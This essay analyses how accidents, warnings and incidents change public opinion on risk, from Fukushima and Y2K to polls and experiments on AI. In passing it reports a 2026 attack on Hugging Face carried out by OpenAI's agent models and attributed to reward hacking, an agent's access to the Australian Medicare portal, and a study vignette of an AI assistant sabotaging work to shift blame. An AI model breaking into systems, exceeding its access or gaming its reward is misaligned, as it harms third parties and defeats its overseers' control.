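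*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, offered a way to think about such differences. People seldom encounter a hazard directly and instead hear about it from scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, any of whom may make the danger seem larger or smaller. A strong public reaction can then lead to new regulations, lost sales or distrust of similar technologies, and these effects may be much greater than the direct harm from the accident.

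Germany fits this description well. Politicians there had argued about nuclear power for decades, and a large party had made closing the plants one of its main aims. Within days of the tsunami, 70% of Germans believed a similar disaster could happen in their country, although the risk of a tsunami there is marginal. People living 50 to 80 kilometres from a reactor became more concerned than people further away, which suggests they were thinking about German reactors as well as Japanese ones.

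The framework is compatible with a large reaction, a small one or none, so researchers can learn from it only if they say in advance which conditions will amplify a risk. When they have done so, the results have been disappointing. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, an analysis of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, found that support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Japan and in those building new reactors, but that press freedom made no difference. Even the finding about distance is uncertain, because when other researchers used polls taken between 1996 and 2016 instead of people's later accounts of how their views had changed, distance and similar national characteristics explained little.

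### From an accident to a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied when disasters lead governments to act. He used the term "focusing event" for an event that is sudden and rare, and that either does harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm is concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time, so officials and companies have no head start in preparing an explanation. Many of the AI incidents of 2026 did not meet that last condition. OpenAI, for example, had a record of its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal four weeks before it emailed the agency responsible.

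Fukushima met all of Birkland's conditions, and Germany responded very quickly. Three days after the tsunami, Angela Merkel's government temporarily shut the eight oldest reactors. By the end of June, parliament had voted, with 513 of 600 votes in favour, to close all of Germany's reactors in stages. The government had favoured nuclear power, and had abandoned an earlier phase-out plan only the previous October.

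In August 2010, 62% of Germans already wanted a complete phase-out of nuclear power, and 71% did after the accident. Opinion turned noticeably among supporters of the governing parties, who might have voted for someone else if the government had kept its policy. The accident gave the government a reason to accept a policy that its opponents had prepared years earlier. Although this looks like a counterexample to Soares's prediction that accidents won't make governments act, it is closer to what Elmore expects of a warning shot, whose effect depends on the work done beforehand.

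Birkland's comparison of disasters also suggests that an event has much more effect when organised groups are ready to use it than when nobody is campaigning on the issue. People can credit an accident with a change that was already under way. American utilities placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the halt in orders.

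### The attention cycle and the American recovery

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls while the problem may hardly change. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first only specialists care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that something can be done. People gradually realise what they would have to give up for a solution, their interest declines, and another issue replaces it, although any new laws or agencies usually survive.

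The months after Three Mile Island resembled the middle of Downs's issue-attention cycle. Support for new plants recovered as coverage faded, then dipped again when the commission's report revived the story. But the cycle describes how much attention people pay to a problem, not what they believe about it, so it shouldn't be applied too widely. In Germany, concern stayed high for years after newspaper coverage of Chernobyl declined.

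American support for nuclear power eventually recovered, but accidents don't explain the timing. In the trend reported by Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, a majority opposed nuclear energy only once, in 2016, five years after Fukushima and at a time when petrol was cheap. By March 2025 support had reached 61%, one point below the record. Pew's figure for support for building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025).

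The newest polls show support for nuclear power still rising. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power in March 2026, up from 32% in 2019 and the highest share Gallup has recorded. However, 53% would still oppose a plant in their own area, ten points fewer than in 2001. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, and both shares had grown since 2022.

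Forgetting could be part of the explanation, because Americans under 35 have no memory of Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. The results by age in Gallup (2026) give this idea only mixed support. Half of adults under 35 would accept a plant in their area, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. But only 40% of the younger group wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, slightly fewer than in the older group. Gallup suggests that rising prices since 2021 may have increased support, and large technology companies have been promoting nuclear power to run their data centres. People seem to judge a dangerous technology partly by how much they need it, and that need can change without any news about its safety.

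### How people forget a flood

Flood insurance shows forgetting more clearly than nuclear polls do, because researchers can count policies. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that the number of policies in flooded communities across the United States rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its old level within about nine years. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did, the number rose by about a third as much. Kasperson and colleagues would call that amplification, since those residents had seen the flood only on television.

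Gallagher compared this pattern with what different kinds of learner would do. A resident who gives every year equal weight would barely change her estimate of the risk after a flood or in the dry years that follow. If her town had 50 dry years on record and then a flood, she would put the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 51, or 2%. After ten more dry years, she would put it at 1 in 61, or 1.6%.

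Her neighbour forgets. He gives last year 90% of the weight of this year, the year before that 81%, and so on, so that a year that is *k* years old has a weight of 0.9 to the power *k*. All his years together then count for only about ten:

*1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … ≈ 10*

Just after the flood, he estimates the yearly chance at 10%. Ten dry years later, the flood has a weight of 0.35, so his estimate has fallen to 3.5%. These figures are invented. Only a model of the second kind produces a large jump followed by a long decline, and Gallagher found that it matched the insurance data best. The same pattern could arise even if nobody forgets, for instance if families who saw the flood move away and newcomers don't know about it.

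The neighbour makes a mistake in both directions, buying insurance when he is most frightened and dropping it while the river is as dangerous as before. Giving more weight to recent years would be sensible for a danger that is changing, as AI may be.

### Extreme weather and belief in climate change

People who live through a flood know it was a flood, but the experience has much less effect on whether they see it as evidence of climate change. Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on weather and opinion in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019) and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events.

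Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure experience. If they ask people whether they have lived through unusual weather, those who already believe in climate change may be more likely to say yes. Researchers can then easily conclude that the experience led to the belief, when the belief led people to report the experience. Weather-station records avoid this problem, which is why Howe and colleagues urged researchers to keep them separate from self-reports.

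Whether an event has any effect can depend on people's existing politics. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger compared Californian neighbourhoods and found that support for costly climate measures on the ballot was five to six percentage points higher within five kilometres of a recent wildfire. Nearly all of that difference came from Democratic areas. The results describe neighbourhoods, so they can't show which residents changed their votes.

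One explanation is that people blame the same event on different causes. A wildfire can be the fault of a hotter climate, a power company or bad forestry, and people's politics affect which of these they find more believable. In terms of Bayes' rule, the neighbours disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose two of them each give climate change a 50% chance of being a serious threat. One thinks such a fire is twice as likely if it is, so the fire should raise her estimate to 67%. The other blames the power company and thinks the fire is equally likely either way, so his estimate should stay at 50%. Both have reasoned correctly from their own assumptions, but they now disagree more than before.

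An AI incident is open to the same kind of dispute. Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's culture, while OpenAI emphasised reward hacking in its account. A reader who accepts Bonta's explanation may conclude that OpenAI needs stricter regulation without becoming more worried about AI in general.

### Self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. AAA, the American motoring association, had asked drivers a few months earlier whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and it asked again in April.

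The share who were afraid rose from 63% to 73%, and among millennials, who had been the least fearful, from 49% to 64%. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had died in California five days after Herzberg, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two crashes. The overall share had been 78% in early 2017, so the accidents reversed about two thirds of the previous year's decline in fear and left people slightly less afraid than they had been 15 months before.

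A year after the crash, fear had hardly declined, with 71% still afraid. Later results are harder to compare with these because AAA changed its question in 2021 to let people say they were unsure. On the new version, 55% were afraid in 2022 and 68% in 2023. That rise was larger than the one in 2018, though no single crash between the two surveys had attracted comparable attention.

In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California withdrew its permit to operate without a driver. Fear of self-driving cars still fell in AAA's surveys, from 68% before the accident to 66% in the next survey and 61% by early 2025. Perhaps this second well-known accident surprised people less than the first, or perhaps the people who might have reacted in 2023 were already afraid.

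Self-driving cars, which use AI themselves, are the closest of these cases to AI risk. But passengers can judge the cars by riding in them, and regulators can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. There is no comparable figure for judging whether AI could escape human control.

### Y2K and the disaster that did not happen

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers in the 1990s realised that these programs might read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm, but others still disagree.

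The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that much of the work to prevent Y2K failures was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and Russia had done far less of it than the United States or Britain, yet they got through the new year about as well. So did many small businesses that had done little to prepare. Quiggin reasoned that the unprepared would have suffered if the danger had been as great as people had warned. He thought most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

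Martyn Thomas, a British computer scientist who had worked on the problem, answered such criticism by saying that engineers had found and corrected serious faults, and that people mistook the engineers' success for proof that there had been nothing to fix. Some faults did get through, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

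A quiet new year in a well-prepared country can't settle whether the Y2K bug was serious. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a quiet new year was 90% if the bug was serious and engineers had repaired it, and 99% if it was never serious. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so someone who was 50% sure beforehand that the bug was serious should still be 48% sure afterward.

Calm in an unprepared country is more informative. The argument about Y2K is largely about how likely such a country was to have a quiet new year if the bug was serious. If the chance was only 20%, compared with 95% if the bug was harmless, the same person's estimate that the bug was serious should fall from 50% to about 17%. Defenders of the repairs answer that countries like Italy depended less on old computer systems and benefited when foreign suppliers corrected software used everywhere. If that raised the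 chance from 20% to 70%, the estimate should fall only to 42%.

Better evidence was available before the deadline. In 1998 an engineer could set a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000 and watch an unrepaired program fail. A company that kept records of such tests could later show sceptics what would have happened without the repairs, at least on its own machines. AI developers can do something similar for faults they correct before release, by publishing what the model did before the correction. They can't test a more capable model that doesn't exist yet, so for dangers expected only in later systems, a successful precaution may be even harder to tell from a needless one.

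## Experiments that test arguments and incidents about AI

Fear of self-driving cars rose after two fatal crashes in March 2018, but AAA had no comparable group of drivers who had never heard of the crashes. A randomised experiment creates a comparison group by randomly assigning people to read a warning about AI or not. If the groups' views then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning is the likely cause. Most of these experiments have tested arguments about AI, and very few have tested incidents.

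### What warnings do to people's concern

Critics often complain that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and all were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

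One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's threats to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. These increases are six or seven per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

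The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this drop just missed significance after correction and did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in every group of the third experiment thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

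Gilardi said in a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that takes the risk of extinction seriously, accepts the finding but objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom". It adds that if the phrase reveals a bias, the result she reported went against that bias.

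The experiments allowed people to rate every harm as serious, but newspaper space, research money and legislators' time are limited. A story about extinction could still displace one about biased software without changing readers' opinions of either. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, but someone may think AI could destroy humanity without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

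Longer texts can change some opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks and major harms to society. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive about whether they had become more afraid of humans losing control.

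Hou and colleagues report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors. The factor for AI's effect on society was about 147,000, meaning their data were about that many times as probable if the packet changed opinions as if it didn't. Opinions therefore almost certainly changed between the two surveys, though the change could still be small. The evidence on safety testing was weaker, with a factor of only 37. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after the reading, so an apparent change of opinion could come from one question being easier to agree with than the other.

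Another 718 people in the study read neutral descriptions of AI, some of which used human terms such as "think". The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions, which suggests that a warning's content matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

The emotional tone of a warning may affect belief and policy support differently. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised perceived risk the most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, because it also made people think regulation could work. But the fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

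### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents were instructed to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference.

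The median rose from 50% to 70%, although most listeners did not change their answer. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose further because people had to choose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. With 89 answers in order, the median is the 45th, which was in the "40–60%" range in the first survey and the "60–80%" range in the second.

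Both medians come from the same 89 people, so a change in who answered cannot explain the rise. But about 180 people attended, and 40 filled in only the first survey. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the true rise was smaller. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People who have just listened to an advocate may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

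Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These results are compatible with Elmore's claim, which is that she expects warning shots to work best on people who already know the argument. She is writing about accidents, and people who know an argument learn less from hearing it again.

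A careful observer would also allow for the choice of speaker, by expecting Soares to make a strong case for alarm and becoming more worried only if the case is stronger than expected.

Researchers get even larger figures when they ask people directly whether they have changed their minds. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said "much more". After Three Mile Island, such answers suggested a much larger change than polls recorded, so the 79% could greatly overstate how far opinion moved.

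### When a real incident replaced a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see how they respond to each passage.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced those warnings in the script with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to the participants, and many were horrified.

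One possible reason is that a company head might describe his product as terrifyingly powerful whether or not the danger was real, because the description also advertises the product. For a listener who suspects this, the warning is little evidence of danger. A break-in at another company is harder to dismiss as advertising.

The script changed in other ways besides the incident. The second version also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator*. Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. There was no control group, and the report doesn't give the groups' sizes or scores. It also names no sponsor, though much of it reads as advice on how to win support for safety rules. The results are a good reason to run a proper experiment, but they can't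 show how much of the improvement came from the incident.

Most participants in the second round had never heard of the attack, although OpenAI had admitted responsibility for it more than three weeks earlier. An incident can only change the minds of people who hear about it. Suppose, for illustration, that the story raises belief in the danger by ten percentage points among people who hear it, and that one person in five does. The national average would then rise by two points, which an ordinary poll could easily miss.

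Support for rules did not depend on the story. Participants in the first round already backed six policies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll published in June, worded several questions in more than one way and presented most policies alongside the strongest objection to them. Support for oversight persisted across the different wordings. If most people already favour safety rules, an incident can raise that support only a little, even if it makes them far more worried.

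### From one AI system to all of them

An incident involving one company's model can make people more worried about AI in general only if they generalise from it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) used stories about an invented incident to test whether people do this. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, described to some as a chatbot and to others as a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and got on with its work.

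People who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind. The effect was about the same whether the assistant was a chatbot or a person. In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. Participants still thought worse of AIs after reading about a bad one, but reading about a bad human didn't change their opinion of humans.

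These experiments support the hope that a warning shot from one company could affect opinion about the whole industry. Generalising can be reasonable, because developers train their models by similar methods, so a fault in one may well exist in others. But Manoli and colleagues asked whether AIs were likely to behave immorally, not whether humans could stop them.

The story also told readers that the assistant had acted on purpose. After a real incident, people argue about whether the AI did, and Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure. Readers may then blame the company. In an earlier study of 513 people, cited by Manoli and colleagues, Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation when a decision ended in harm.

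People must also recognise a failure before they can learn from it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios that drew on publicly reported incidents but involved an invented chatbot, Waso. In one, Waso claims that no African country has a name beginning with K. In another, it answers a research question with long extracts from a paywalled newspaper.

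Li and colleagues studied everyday chatbot use. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as false statements, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. Because the study was about everyday chatbot use, its results apply only loosely to agents that break into computers. Still, people who judge AI by its answers would have needed someone to tell them about the July attack.

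### Whether to lead with everyday harms

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking first about jobs and children, so that the public cares enough about AI to demand rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

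A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 aimed to find out which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall.

The extinction messages' last place in the survey doesn't mean that they fail, because a ranking puts something last even if every message works. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction do raise concern. People may also have rejected the extinction messages simply because they didn't believe them, so the survey can't test the psychological explanation. The researchers who ran the survey work for campaigning and policy organisations, and were looking for messages that would mobilise people.

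Whether a message described an everyday harm or a catastrophe also didn't reliably predict how persuasive it was. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while messages about inequality and mental health were more often among the least persuasive. Each theme had only three single-sentence messages, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health average. People may respond to a danger they can picture, whatever its size. The Hugging Face attack could have made loss of control easier to picture than it was in 2025.

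Visible harm had already drawn attention to AI policy before that attack. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no public interest in "AI regulation" in search data until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches measure attention rather than belief, and the people searching may have wanted to protect children without thinking about the risk of losing control of AI.

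The main difficulty with leading with everyday harms is that voters may respond by asking for policies that would not prevent a catastrophe. A voter who fears for her job may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, but neither would stop an AI agent from escaping. Engagious had expected listeners who agreed about present problems to then accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first round many did not, and Engagious concluded that the script needed a real example between the two arguments.

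### The missing experiment

Researchers are running many experiments on opinion about AI, but these often concern its economic effects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and the economy. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial in which 1,500 people would watch videos about technology replacing workers, technology helping workers, or an unrelated economics topic. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to test short lessons on AI's effects. Another registered trial, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, is about handing decisions on weapons or court cases to AI, with or without human oversight.

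A brief search of papers and trial registries found no experiment that randomly assigned people to read either news of a real AI incident or evidence that AI systems had behaved safely, though one may exist. An experiment on AI in tax, welfare and policing comes fairly close to testing reassuring evidence. Efficiency gains at first raised people's trust but made them feel less in control, and both fell sharply when the risks became prominent.

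A better test would have six groups, each reading a text of the same length:

| Group | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Control | An article that has nothing to do with AI |
| Argument | The bare case that AI could escape human control |
| Fiction | A vivid story that makes the same case, with a clear label saying it is invented |
| Incident, contained | A report of the Hugging Face attack that ends with OpenAI shutting its tests down on the day its alarms went off |
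| Incident, nearly missed | The same report, ending with the days the agents ran before OpenAI understood what they were doing |
| Safe performance | A true record of good behaviour, such as the great majority of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs that involved no break-in |

The two incident reports would test whether presenting a near miss as reassuring or alarming changes people's views of AI risk as it does their views of hurricane risk. Comparing the incident with the story and the argument would show whether an event has to be real to change people's opinions, or only vivid.

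Participants would state how likely they think loss of control is, how much they worry about it, and which policies they support. Measuring salience requires a separate survey some weeks later that doesn't mention AI at first. The researchers should repeat the other questions then and again after six months. If the effect has disappeared by then, that would count against the hope that incidents change minds permanently.

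The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people's estimates of the danger have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points between two groups. At the usual standard of significance, each group needs:

*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 5² ≈ 565 people*

If a third of participants drop out before the last survey, each group must start with about 850 people, or 5,100 in all. To test Elmore's claim, researchers must find out whether an incident moves people who know the argument five points further than people who don't. That comparison alone requires about 4,500 people, four times as many as a simple comparison of two groups.

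Researchers could also check whether people react too much or too little by their own standards. A week before the experiment, they would ask participants who hadn't heard of the attack how likely such an event would be if AI were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous and answers 50% and 25%, her answers imply a likelihood ratio of 2, so reading about the attack should raise her estimate to about 18%. By her own standards, she overreacts if she jumps to 40% and underreacts if she stays at 10%.

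## Opinion polls before and after the incidents of 2026

A national poll can't randomly assign people to read about an attack, as an experiment can, but it includes people who came across the news on their own and people who missed it. To learn whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion, a pollster needs to have asked the same question in the same way before and after the middle of July, and few have done so. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, and names two recurring YouGov surveys among the exceptions. One is about jobs and the other is about whether robots will become more intelligent than people, and neither covers loss of control.

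### The jump of 2023

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and the dates come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Interviews | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
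|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Between Pew's 2022 and 2023 polls, less than eight months apart, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points, although no AI disaster happened in that time. About two thirds of the change came from people who had felt both emotions equally. Pew reworded its question after 2021 but used the same words in both of these polls, so the wording can't explain the rise.

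ChatGPT probably explains much of it. OpenAI released the program on 30 November 2022. Pew ran its survey two weeks later, when most people had not tried it, and found no change. By the next summer millions of people had used it and almost everyone had heard of it.

Warnings are another possible cause. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, 43% were. The May statement therefore did not lastingly raise this concern. The March letter may have had more effect, but there is no earlier poll to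 compare with April's.

Fear for jobs explains the jump less well. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 16 among those aged 65 and over, most of whom have stopped working. A rise of nearly the same size at every age suggests a cause that reached everyone, such as the arrival of ChatGPT and the news coverage that came with it, although older people may worry about their grandchildren's jobs. Polls can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the coverage, because most people encountered both together.

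The jump counts against the idea that opinion moves only after an accident. But Pew's question covers every reason for concern, from cheating at school to extinction, and it measures whether people are more concerned than excited, not how concerned they are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

### What people concluded from the quiet years

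In Pew's polls, the national share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed from 2023 to 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, however, it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, and these changes largely cancelled out.

Fear of extinction from AI seems to have declined. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 Americans from the end of 2024, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, seven percentage points fewer than in YouGov's poll a year earlier. Both surveys used the same wording, and the drop is about twice what sampling error would usually produce, though a difference in how they recruited respondents could explain some of it.

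Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar dip. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise after 2025 returned the share to about its 2023 level. Gallup's article gives only the year of each survey, so it's unclear whether the 2026 survey came before or after the July attack on Hugging Face.

These declines are in the direction Bayes' rule predicts after a year or two without a catastrophe. If many people became slightly less worried, a good number of them could move from "somewhat concerned" to "not very concerned". But the novelty of ChatGPT was also wearing off, and the polls can't show whether that or the absence of a catastrophe reassured people.

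In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If harmless experience reassures people, frequent users should have been less worried than everyone else. They may have been more worried because early users were also more likely to read about AI.

By 2026 the pattern had reversed, at least on other questions. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. In Chapman University's annual fear survey, carried out in April, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would damage the political process,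 compared with 55% of people who never used it, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report.

Neither result proves that using AI calms people, because people who dislike AI are likely to avoid it. In Annenberg's figures, for example, the share of non-users grew from 16% to 21% between early spring and summer. If the people who stopped using AI were the ones unhappy with it, the remaining users would look more content and the non-users more hostile, even if nobody had changed their mind.

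The Chapman researchers first included questions specifically about AI in 2026. AI's first appearance among Americans' ten greatest fears that year, which the Greek article reports in its headline, therefore can't show that fear of AI had grown.

### A belief that few people act on

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, six weeks before the attack. The magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

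Twenty-five percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI in their top two. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore only slightly more likely than other voters to rank AI that highly, at roughly 7% compared with about 5%.

The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement. A voter can put the cost of living and health care first because they affect her this month, and still care about a disaster she expects in forty years. She may also doubt that her vote could prevent it. Some respondents probably hadn't thought about extinction until the pollster raised it, and agreed without much conviction.

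Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, worried that only a crisis would make AI more salient. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but they gave little indication of how badly Republicans would suffer politically until the court overturned it. The comparison is limited because the court's decision changed the law for millions of women at once, while the July attack changed nothing in most people's lives.

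### The months before the attack

One writer discussed earlier claimed that concern had grown very fast from the start of 2026 without any disaster. Polls of the general public from before mid-July mostly don't support this. Pew's figure rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026. Annenberg interviewed largely the same people in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%.

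Some opinions did become more negative, though the change began before the incidents. In August 2025, 32% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2026, 26% did (YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026). That drop is slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce.

Expectations about jobs changed much more. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Pew's surveys, which asked about the next 20 years, the share rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and their general concern also grew most. Fear for jobs may therefore explain the change among the young after 2023, but it doesn't explain the jump among all ages.

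Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, grew fastest. In Annenberg's panel, the share of people who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Among Republicans it rose from 39% to 54%. The 1,241 people who answered both times showed the same change, so it doesn't come from a different mix of respondents.

Annenberg finished its summer interviews on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack. Half the sample had answered by 28 June. The incidents therefore contributed almost nothing to the 12-point rise in opposition to data centres. People's general outlook on AI did not change over the same period.

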